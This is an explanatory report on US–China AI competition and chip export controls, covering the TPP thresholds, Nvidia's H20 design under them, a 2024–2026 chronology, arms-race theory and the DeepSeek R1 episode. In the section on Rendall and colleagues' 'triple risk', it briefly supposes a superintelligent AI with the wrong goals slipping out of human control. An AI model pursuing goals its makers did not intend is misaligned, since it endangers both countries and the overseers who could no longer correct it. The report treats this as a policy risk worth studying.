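# US–China AI Competition and Chip Export Controls Since 2024: Has It Been an Arms Race?

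## How chip export controls work

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced artificial-intelligence chips and the machines that make them. These export controls make it illegal to send a listed item to a listed place, user or use without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS tightened the controls repeatedly under President Biden and has both tightened and loosened them under President Trump. American officials and company executives often describe the underlying competition with China as an arms race. Many of the disputes since 2024 have been about particular chips and small differences between them.

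### Why AI takes so many chips, and who makes them

A large AI model is a set of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts those numbers a little each time. Running the finished model to answer a request, called inference, uses the numbers without changing them. Both consist mostly of multiplying grids of numbers together. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first developed for video games, does thousands of these multiplications in parallel. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that this parallel design suits AI much better than an ordinary processor does, and that GPUs have become the standard hardware for it.

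In January 2025, BIS used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training as its threshold for the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At that peak, one H100 would need some 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand would need about four months, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Developers therefore wire thousands of chips together in data centres, and a company with millions of users needs thousands more to respond to their requests. This computing power is known in the field as "compute".

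Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips. Its American rival AMD has nearly caught up on paper. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic, but they did not expect many customers to switch, partly because Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is more efficient and more widely supported than AMD's equivalent.

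TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures both companies' chips. To print the finest circuits, a chip factory needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. The Dutch government blocks their export to China. *Balancing the Ledger*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the block should in principle keep China from making the most advanced chips, the two- and three-nanometre generations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. It is hard to make, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

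If one of these firms refuses a buyer, the buyer has few other suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that because the suppliers are concentrated in the United States and a few allied countries, those countries could use export controls as "nonproliferation tools", a term from nuclear weapons policy.

### Licences, lists and the reach of American law

BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips under the number 3A090. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which publishes in advance how it intends to treat each class of application. A presumption of denial means that BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. Case-by-case review is looser, and BIS weighs each application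 on its merits. For some destinations, BIS presumes approval.

Licensing decisions depend on both the chip's destination and the buyer's parent company. In CSET's analysis of the October 2023 rules, BIS would probably refuse a licence to ship an H100 to China or to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. It would probably approve the same chip for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French firm. It would decide case by case on exports to a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese internet company.

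The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive specified American technology without a licence. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, is the best-known entry. The Congressional Research Service points out that the list covers only the firms and subsidiaries that BIS has named, so an unlisted company can buy on a listed one's behalf. In September 2025 BIS added several Chinese firms that it accused of supplying controlled equipment to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker already on the list.

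Controls on use can cover items that the other controls don't. An exporter may need a licence for a component it could otherwise ship freely if it knows that the buyer will put the component in a Chinese supercomputer.

American export controls also apply abroad, which matters because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and advanced chip factories depend on all of these. BIS used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips and extended it in 2022 to AI chips in general. A Chinese company that designs a powerful chip with American software therefore cannot lawfully have TSMC make it without a licence. However, TSMC cannot measure a chip's performance from the design files alone, as CSET noted, and had to rely largely on what customers told it. Since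 January 2025, BIS has required chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip until they can show otherwise, for example with a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved.

### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. It gave its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". It also cited China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and an American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

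These reasons concern the Chinese army and police, yet the controls covered every buyer in China, including companies that wanted chips for shopping sites or translation. BIS justified this breadth by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian and defence industries. It argued that the policy makes it hard for an exporter to tell which goods will end up in weapons, so controls aimed only at known military users lose their effect. Readers who accept that premise will consider a narrower rule close to useless, while those who doubt it will see the rule as a restraint on a whole economy.

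The rule required a licence for chips above a set performance, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also covered chipmaking equipment and goods for supercomputers, and it required Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. It widened the range of foreign-made goods that needed a licence to go to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed China used for nuclear-weapons work. Much of the rule took effect within days. When companies complained about the haste, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment it meant to withhold.

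To draw its line BIS needed a number for a chip's power. It now calls that number total processing performance, or TPP, and defines it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers count this step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length puts the different formats on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's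 formats give different results, the highest TPP applies. BIS disregards the doubled speed that manufacturers also advertise for "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zero.

In 2022 the control covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, only just met both conditions. Nvidia's datasheet lists 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The H100 is far above the TPP threshold. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits with sparsity. Without sparsity the figure is 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

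The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by designing chips that met only one. It released two that it could legally sell in China, the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips' processors as basically identical to the originals, but the links were slower. The A800's ran at 400 gigabytes a second.

### The rule of October 2023 and the H20

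The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) stated that chips below the old threshold could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Officials worried that models trained on such chips could be used in unmanned combat systems, missile guidance and cyberattacks. They had also found Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. The new rule therefore extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

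For the chips themselves, BIS dropped the test of link speed and added one of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have made up for weaker chips by ordering more small ones. For chips meant for data centres the thresholds became:

- An ordinary licence, with a presumption of denial for China, at a TPP of 4,800 or more, or at a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
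- Advance notice to BIS, which then has 25 days to object, at a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia designed the H20 around these figures. The chip performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, according to the specifications in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. That gives a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 at which the notice requirement begins for chips of low density. To stay under the density limit of 3.2 as well, a chip with that TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. The H20 is therefore a very large chip that does much less arithmetic than its size would allow. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis observed in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had placed its new Chinese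 models at the limits for both performance and density. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 links of 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the A800's, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 8 bits, without sparsity | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | October 2023 thresholds |
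| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Above |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 | Above |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Above |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Below |

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's most powerful chip of 2025, the B300, has 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the best chip that the rules then allowed China to buy. They compare single chips and assume that the controls hold and that no seller outside the controls' reach offers China an equivalent.

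Sellers objected to the controls from the start. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and was keeping them as focused as it could.

### What TPP leaves out

A chip with low TPP can still have high memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data from its memory (second-to-last column of the table). The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but about 20% more memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed usually matters more for training, and it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100 on that measure, but bandwidth can matter more for running a finished model.

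A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. Each token also requires roughly 140 billion operations, so the H100's processor could in principle handle some 14,000 tokens a second and the H20's some 2,100. With a single user, both processors are therefore idle nearly all the time, and Nvidia could remove most of the H20's processing power without slowing it down. This calculation somewhat favors the H20, because operators serve many users together and read the model once for all of them, which makes processing power matter more. Still, SemiAnalysis put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models.

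The omission of memory was at least partly deliberate, since BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds to catch chips for *training*, and said so. As a result, TPP can rank two chips in the wrong order for anyone who mainly wants to run models. It also doesn't distinguish the H200 from the H100. The two have the same peak arithmetic speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and 43% more bandwidth, and a buyer who runs large models would pay for the difference. The omission matters more with each generation, because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips as a whole doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth took between 3.29 and 3.41 years to double.

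In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, but only as a separate product. The control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 stayed legal to export.

TPP also measures the performance of a single chip, so it does not limit how many chips a buyer may own. The 2023 rule did not stop a Chinese company from renting H100s in another firm's data centre. BIS asked for public comments on such rentals but did not settle the question.

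### Chronology, December 2024 to December 2026

The Congressional Research Service gives dates for most US actions up to September 2025, and Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* continues the timeline to late November 2026.

- **2 December 2024:** BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, in what CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* calls a bombshell.
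- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- **20 January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration requires a licence for sales of the H20 to China.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces the end of the Diffusion Rule and warns companies against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips.
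- **July 2025:** BIS lifts a new licence requirement on chip-design software after China agrees to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.
- **August 2025:** BIS approves the H20 and AMD's MI308 for China, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- **30 October 2025:** Trump and Xi Jinping meet in South Korea and agree a trade truce that covers rare earths.
- **8 December 2025:** Trump announces that he will allow sales of the H200 to China for a 25% fee, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts.
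- **15 January 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves the H200 to case-by-case review.
- **March 2026:** US prosecutors charge three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of technology to China.
- **November 2026:** BIS formally replaces the Diffusion Rule, adding licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two other countries and limiting chip sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms.
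- **December 2026:** Congress considers adding chip-tracking requirements to its annual defence bill.

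## What an arms race is, and who says this is one

Doug Burgum, the American interior secretary, says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) plays a clip of this remark, and two specialists, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, respond that the idea of a race oversimplifies what the two countries are doing. Political scientists define "arms race" more narrowly than politicians use it, and their definitions make the disagreement easier to test.

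### Definitions from political science

In *Arms Races*, the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The word "competitive" excludes buildups that a state undertakes to help its industry, or because it thinks it needs the forces whatever anyone else does. Huntington didn't count the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s as part of a race, because it was apparently unrelated to any other country's fleet. He also rejected the idea of a general arms race among many powers, which he thought was either no race at all or several two-sided races added together.

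The strategist Colin Gray proposed a similar definition in 1971. The parties must see each other as adversaries, increase or improve their armaments quickly, and shape their forces in light of what the other has done and may do next. In a later essay, republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), Gray warned that arms races are hard to identify. States that might fight each other routinely arm themselves, so rivalry and armament are likely to occur together even without an arms race.

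Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, had already put the idea into mathematics. The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. a and b measure how much a country's existing arms slow further growth, an effect Richardson called "fatigue". The constants g and h represent grievance, which leads a country to arm even when its rival has no arms.

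If ab is larger than kl, both countries eventually stop adding arms. For example, if a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 10, both countries settle at 20 units, because 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 0. If k and l rise to 1.5, each increase provokes a larger one, and both stockpiles grow without limit.

Richardson's equations have no separate term for stopping a rival from arming, which is roughly what an export control is for. One way to include it is to raise the rival's fatigue, b. If the second country's b rises from 1 to 1.5 in the stable example, that country settles at 12 units and the country that imposed the control settles at 16. But if the control also angers the rival enough to double its grievance from 10 to 20, both countries settle at 20 units, the same level as without the control. The numbers are invented, but a good part of the argument about chips is over which of these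 two effects is larger.

According to Smith, most surveys of the research find little evidence of stable equations of this kind in countries' military spending. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. A deeper difficulty is what Smith calls an identification problem. Two countries' spending can rise together because each reacts to the other, because each has a powerful arms industry at home, or because both fear a third country, and the spending data look the same in all three cases.

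All of these definitions are about weapons, and AI is a general technology. The defence analyst Paul Scharre also makes this point in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), but his main argument is about military spending. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of both sides. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, to be normal, and put growth in arms races above 10% and sometimes as high as 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon had spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget, and concluded that there was no AI arms race. Private investment would make the total far larger, but most of it doesn't go into weapons. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the Pentagon's budget at roughly 1% and described the contest as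 an "adoption competition" between military organisations.

Scharre's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small share of a budget can grow very fast. The Pentagon's requests for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year before inflation, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. But Wallace meant a country's whole military budget, so growth in one small part of it would not have met his test. Scharre prefers the label "security dilemma". He takes his definition from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. This category is broader than an arms race, and a country can be in a security dilemma without any unusual spending.

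### Four tests

Four tests for whether two countries are racing follow from this literature: reciprocity, denial, a shared goal and the absence of restraint. They do not establish whether what the countries are racing for is a weapon.

Reciprocity corresponds to Richardson's k and l. The best evidence for it is a decision that follows a move by the rival, that officials explain by that move, and that they probably would not have made otherwise. Programmes that continue at their own pace whatever the other side does are evidence against it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls this pattern "parallel modernization" and lists it among the reasons why arms races don't reliably lead to war. Smith's identification problem is especially serious here because American AI companies are also racing one another. Chan attributes their enormous spending on data centres to a contest among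 American laboratories to build the most capable systems. Competition between OpenAI and Google could produce much the same spending even if China had no AI industry.

Denial means that each country withholds what the other needs. Huntington and Gray wrote only about building, but both treated power as relative, and a country can also gain relative power by slowing its rival, as the nuclear powers tried to do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a full AI race has begun, partly because they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear race. A ban counts as denial if the government keeps it when sales would be profitable and when the rival offers something for lifting it. Selling the item for a fee counts against denial, and so does a ban imposed mainly to trade it away.

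Two countries share a goal when both want the same capability, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. They need not build identical things. Smith mentions the old contest between castle design and siege machinery, in which each side's improvements threatened the other. It would be evidence of a shared goal if both governments described and funded the same capability, or if one built something specifically to counter the other's. The test fails if each could get what it wanted without threatening the other.

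The absence of restraint is a criterion drawn from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Smith names as the other influential model of arms races, each country does better by arming whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither armed. A government in this position gives up safeguards it would otherwise want. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, came close to this reasoning when he wrote, in a passage quoted by the law and national security site Lawfare, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.) Limits that both sides accept are evidence against an arms race, and so are limits that one side adopts alone even though they slow it down. Scrapping a rule that a government disliked anyway is weak evidence either way.

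A contest that ends in an agreement can still have been an arms race. Huntington listed 13 arms races between 1840 and his own day. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, it counted five that had ended in war and three, including a naval race between Argentina and Chile, that had ended in arms control.

The four tests don't have equal weight. Huntington and Gray both require reciprocity, so a competition without it is not an arms race by their definitions, however hard each side tries to cut off the other's supplies. Denial is the least established test, since no classic definition requires it.

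### Three other descriptions

If the tests fail, one other possible explanation for the two governments' behavior is a contest for market share. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, from another Washington think tank, points out that profit drives AI innovation and that the leading companies don't build weapons. It treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success for both companies and countries. If this is right, a government should want its companies to sell to its rival's companies, and should worry most about them losing customers to foreign suppliers.

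The competition could also be described as trade bargaining, in which each side holds controls that it can exchange for concessions. The July 2025 exchange of chip-design software for rare-earth magnets resembles a tariff negotiation more than a naval race. If this description is right, controls will tighten and loosen more with the state of the talks than with changes in the technology.

The two countries may also be pursuing different goals, even if both efforts are large and fast. Chan describes China's leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices, while American laboratories aim to build systems that can do nearly any mental work.

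The descriptions can overlap. Stefka Schmid and three co-authors published a study of national AI policies in 2025. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a summary by their research group PEASEC, reports a middle ground in which governments mix economic interests with security and the wish for status. A single export rule may therefore have several explanations, and documents from the time are a better guide to them than speeches.

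### The hawks: a race to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Hawks on chip exports hold that the first country to build AGI could gain a permanent advantage over all others. Transformer traces this view to three beliefs that spread among Washington officials after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would keep the advantage.

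Chips matter in this argument because the United States and its allies control the supply. If China cannot make enough good chips before AGI arrives, withholding them could decide the outcome. The argument depends on AGI arriving soon, because China would have time to build its own chip industry if AGI were 20 years away. It also depends on rapid progress, because a lead of a few months would be worth little if progress were gradual.

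Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely circulated essay, he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply. He also argued that a lead would help with safety. Rendall and colleagues quote his view that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to make its systems safe. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. This is a serious argument for export controls even for someone who fears the technology more than China, since two countries that are level with each other have little room to slow down.

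Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and credited the idea to a draft from the research organisation RAND. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would expand their AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for moving to liberal democracy. Countries that declined would face a military with better AI.

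In the same year the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, modeled on the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In January 2025 reporters from Axios, an American news outlet, wrote that every move by Biden's senior officials had been "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". BIS gave other reasons for the chip rule of October 2022, weapons and surveillance, and issued it before ChatGPT existed. The desire to win a race to AGI therefore explains the later tightening better than it explains the original decision. Chris McGuire and David Feith, both former National Security Council officials, have since argued for strict controls in the disputes over individual chips.

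### The sellers: a world on American technology

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, wanted to win the race too. To him, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack includes the chips, the software written for them and the models that run on top. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI and relies heavily on wide adoption of American technology. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

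The sellers argue that Chinese developers depend on Nvidia's CUDA platform and have little reason to switch to another company's chips while they can buy Nvidia's. A ban, they say, forces the switch and gives Chinese chipmakers a large market with no American competition, along with the revenue and practice they need to improve. Sacks concluded that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to build its own. Chan, who does not sell chips, accepts part of this argument. He thinks the controls have limited Chinese laboratories' computing power and slowed them down in the near term, but have also pushed Chinese policymakers towards a fully self-reliant chip industry.

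Hawks and sellers thus use the same slogan but recommend opposite policies, because they define winning differently. A hawk would oppose a shipment of Nvidia's H200 chips to a Chinese AI company because it gives the rival computing power in the years when computing power may decide who reaches AGI. A seller would support it because it means more programmers who depend on CUDA and less money for Huawei. They could agree on the number of chips and what the chips can do, and still disagree about whether to allow the shipment.

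Each side also relies on a prediction about China. The sellers' argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to buy American chips. If Beijing plans to replace those chips anyway, the sales only keep Chinese developers supplied until the replacements are ready. The hawks' argument works only if the controls hold and AGI arrives before China's own chip industry catches up.

Smith repeats the historian Joseph Maiolo's warning that arms races, unlike athletic races, have no finish line. The hawks' race is unusual because it is supposed to end with AGI. Edelman doubts that anyone will see the moment AGI is reached. "There's not going to be some switch that flips," he told Brookings, adding that one could argue some form of AGI already exists. If he is right, winning may not be a single event, and hawks would have to show that a lead of a certain size, kept for a certain time, justifies the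 sacrifices it requires. The sellers' race is closer to a contest over a technical standard, which has no end point.

### The sceptics: a story that may come true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that the race is largely a fiction. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says China's leaders treat AI as a tool for meeting their economic, political and social aims over the next five years. China's main national AI plan does not mention AGI.

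The claim is strongest when it concerns superintelligence, but it goes too far when applied to competition in general. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects Chinese statements that sound much like American ones. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and a prominent computer scientist wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was a commanding height in the competition among major powers. Abiri adds that China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content. He acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public messages, because its internal debates are closed. Edelman goes further, and thinks that American officials often use the race to justify policies after the fact, while in China the idea is more "baked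 into the dynamic".

The sceptics have better evidence about which Americans have profited from the arms-race story. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, which had a $249 million Defense Department deal from 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

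Companies have also used China as an argument against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and, by Transformer's count, invoked it in every policy proposal. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI also warned that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Anthropic, which wants stricter chip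 controls, asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment.

Politicians took up the same argument. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which didn't become law. Its supporters warned that America would lose the arms race without it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

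This record shows that companies found the race useful, but they may still have been right about it. Huntington counts the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 as a real one, even though British shipyards made money from it. Rendall and colleagues, who share many of the sceptics' doubts, think that some of the people who promote the story of an AI race probably believe it. Companies also have commercial motives both for and against chip export controls. Nvidia earns money when China is allowed to buy its chips, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use them.

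The critics have interests and loyalties as well. Transformer's article draws on a paper that the article's writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, which Transformer names among the influences on Biden's chip policy. The lobbying does justify discounting what American companies say about Chinese intentions, and Chinese budgets, plans and conduct are better evidence of them.

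Ó hÉigeartaigh worries most that talk of an AI race could help create one. If American leaders keep announcing a race for dominance, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to compete, and the Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution will lose arguments at home. Samm Sacks saw a small example of this at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House published the Action Plan while she was there, and a Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were pushing for safety guardrails. In Richardson's equations, talk of a race would raise China's grievance or make China react more strongly to every American advance.

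One remark at a conference is weak evidence that Chinese policy changed. The argument is also hard to test, because if China does begin a crash programme for superintelligence, hawks will say they predicted it and sceptics will say the hawks caused it. The order of events and the reasons Chinese officials gave at the time would help to decide between them. But it would still be hard to separate the effect of American speeches from that of the chip controls, which give China a reason to respond no matter how American officials describe them.

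### A race that both sides could lose

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote their October 2026 paper for specialists in international relations. They think that a race to superintelligence is possible but has probably not started, and that the United States should avoid provoking one. The "triple risk" in the paper's title refers to losing the race, causing a war and losing control of the AI.

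The paper points out that an American win, which American hawks tend to assume, is not guaranteed. War could start in several ways. Military AI would leave commanders less time to decide in a crisis. AI systems are also much harder to count than missiles, so each government might misjudge the other's strength. And a state that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. The paper gives reasons to doubt such an attack, since both countries have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It still describes the danger as real, particularly over Taiwan, where so many of the chips are made.

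The third risk had no equivalent in earlier arms races. Building AGI carelessly is faster than building it safely, so a country that cares most about being first will cut back on safety work, keep its methods secret and stop cooperating with its rival's researchers. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would threaten both countries equally.

Aschenbrenner would reply that a large lead would give America time to be cautious. Rendall and colleagues object that China might act before America had built such a lead, and that a government with a monopoly on superintelligence could use it against its own citizens. They add that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether such a system would be safe, so it might never use the lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. A different president could answer this last objection, but the other two would remain.

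Part of their evidence that no full race has begun is that the United States has licensed H200 chips for China, which a government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to do. They recommend that the two countries do more safety research, both separately and together, and share the results with each other. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They are less certain about binding limits on AI, because inspectors would need deep access to data centres and better algorithms might eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware.

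Their argument doesn't settle what to do about chip exports. Strict controls might slow the most dangerous work in China and give everyone more time, or they might convince Beijing that the race has already started.

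## DeepSeek's R1 model and the claim that the controls had failed

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, financed by High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had built up earlier. In late December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Both are open-weight, meaning DeepSeek published their parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. The company said that training V3 had cost less than $6 million, on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed.

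R1 was about as good as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students, versus 79.2% for o1. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% versus 75.7%) and on one of the programming tests (53.3% versus 61.7%).

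By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American App Store, DW reported. Investors worried that AI developers would buy fewer chips if they could do so much with so few. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, erasing $589 billion of its market value. This was the largest one-day loss in US stock market history and more than double the previous record, according to The Edge Singapore. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, whose data-centre businesses rely on Nvidia's chips, each fell by at least 8.7%, NBC DFW reported. President Trump told Republican lawmakers that evening that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries". But Senator John Cornyn called the open model "good news" because American companies could build on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*.

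### What the $5.6 million covered

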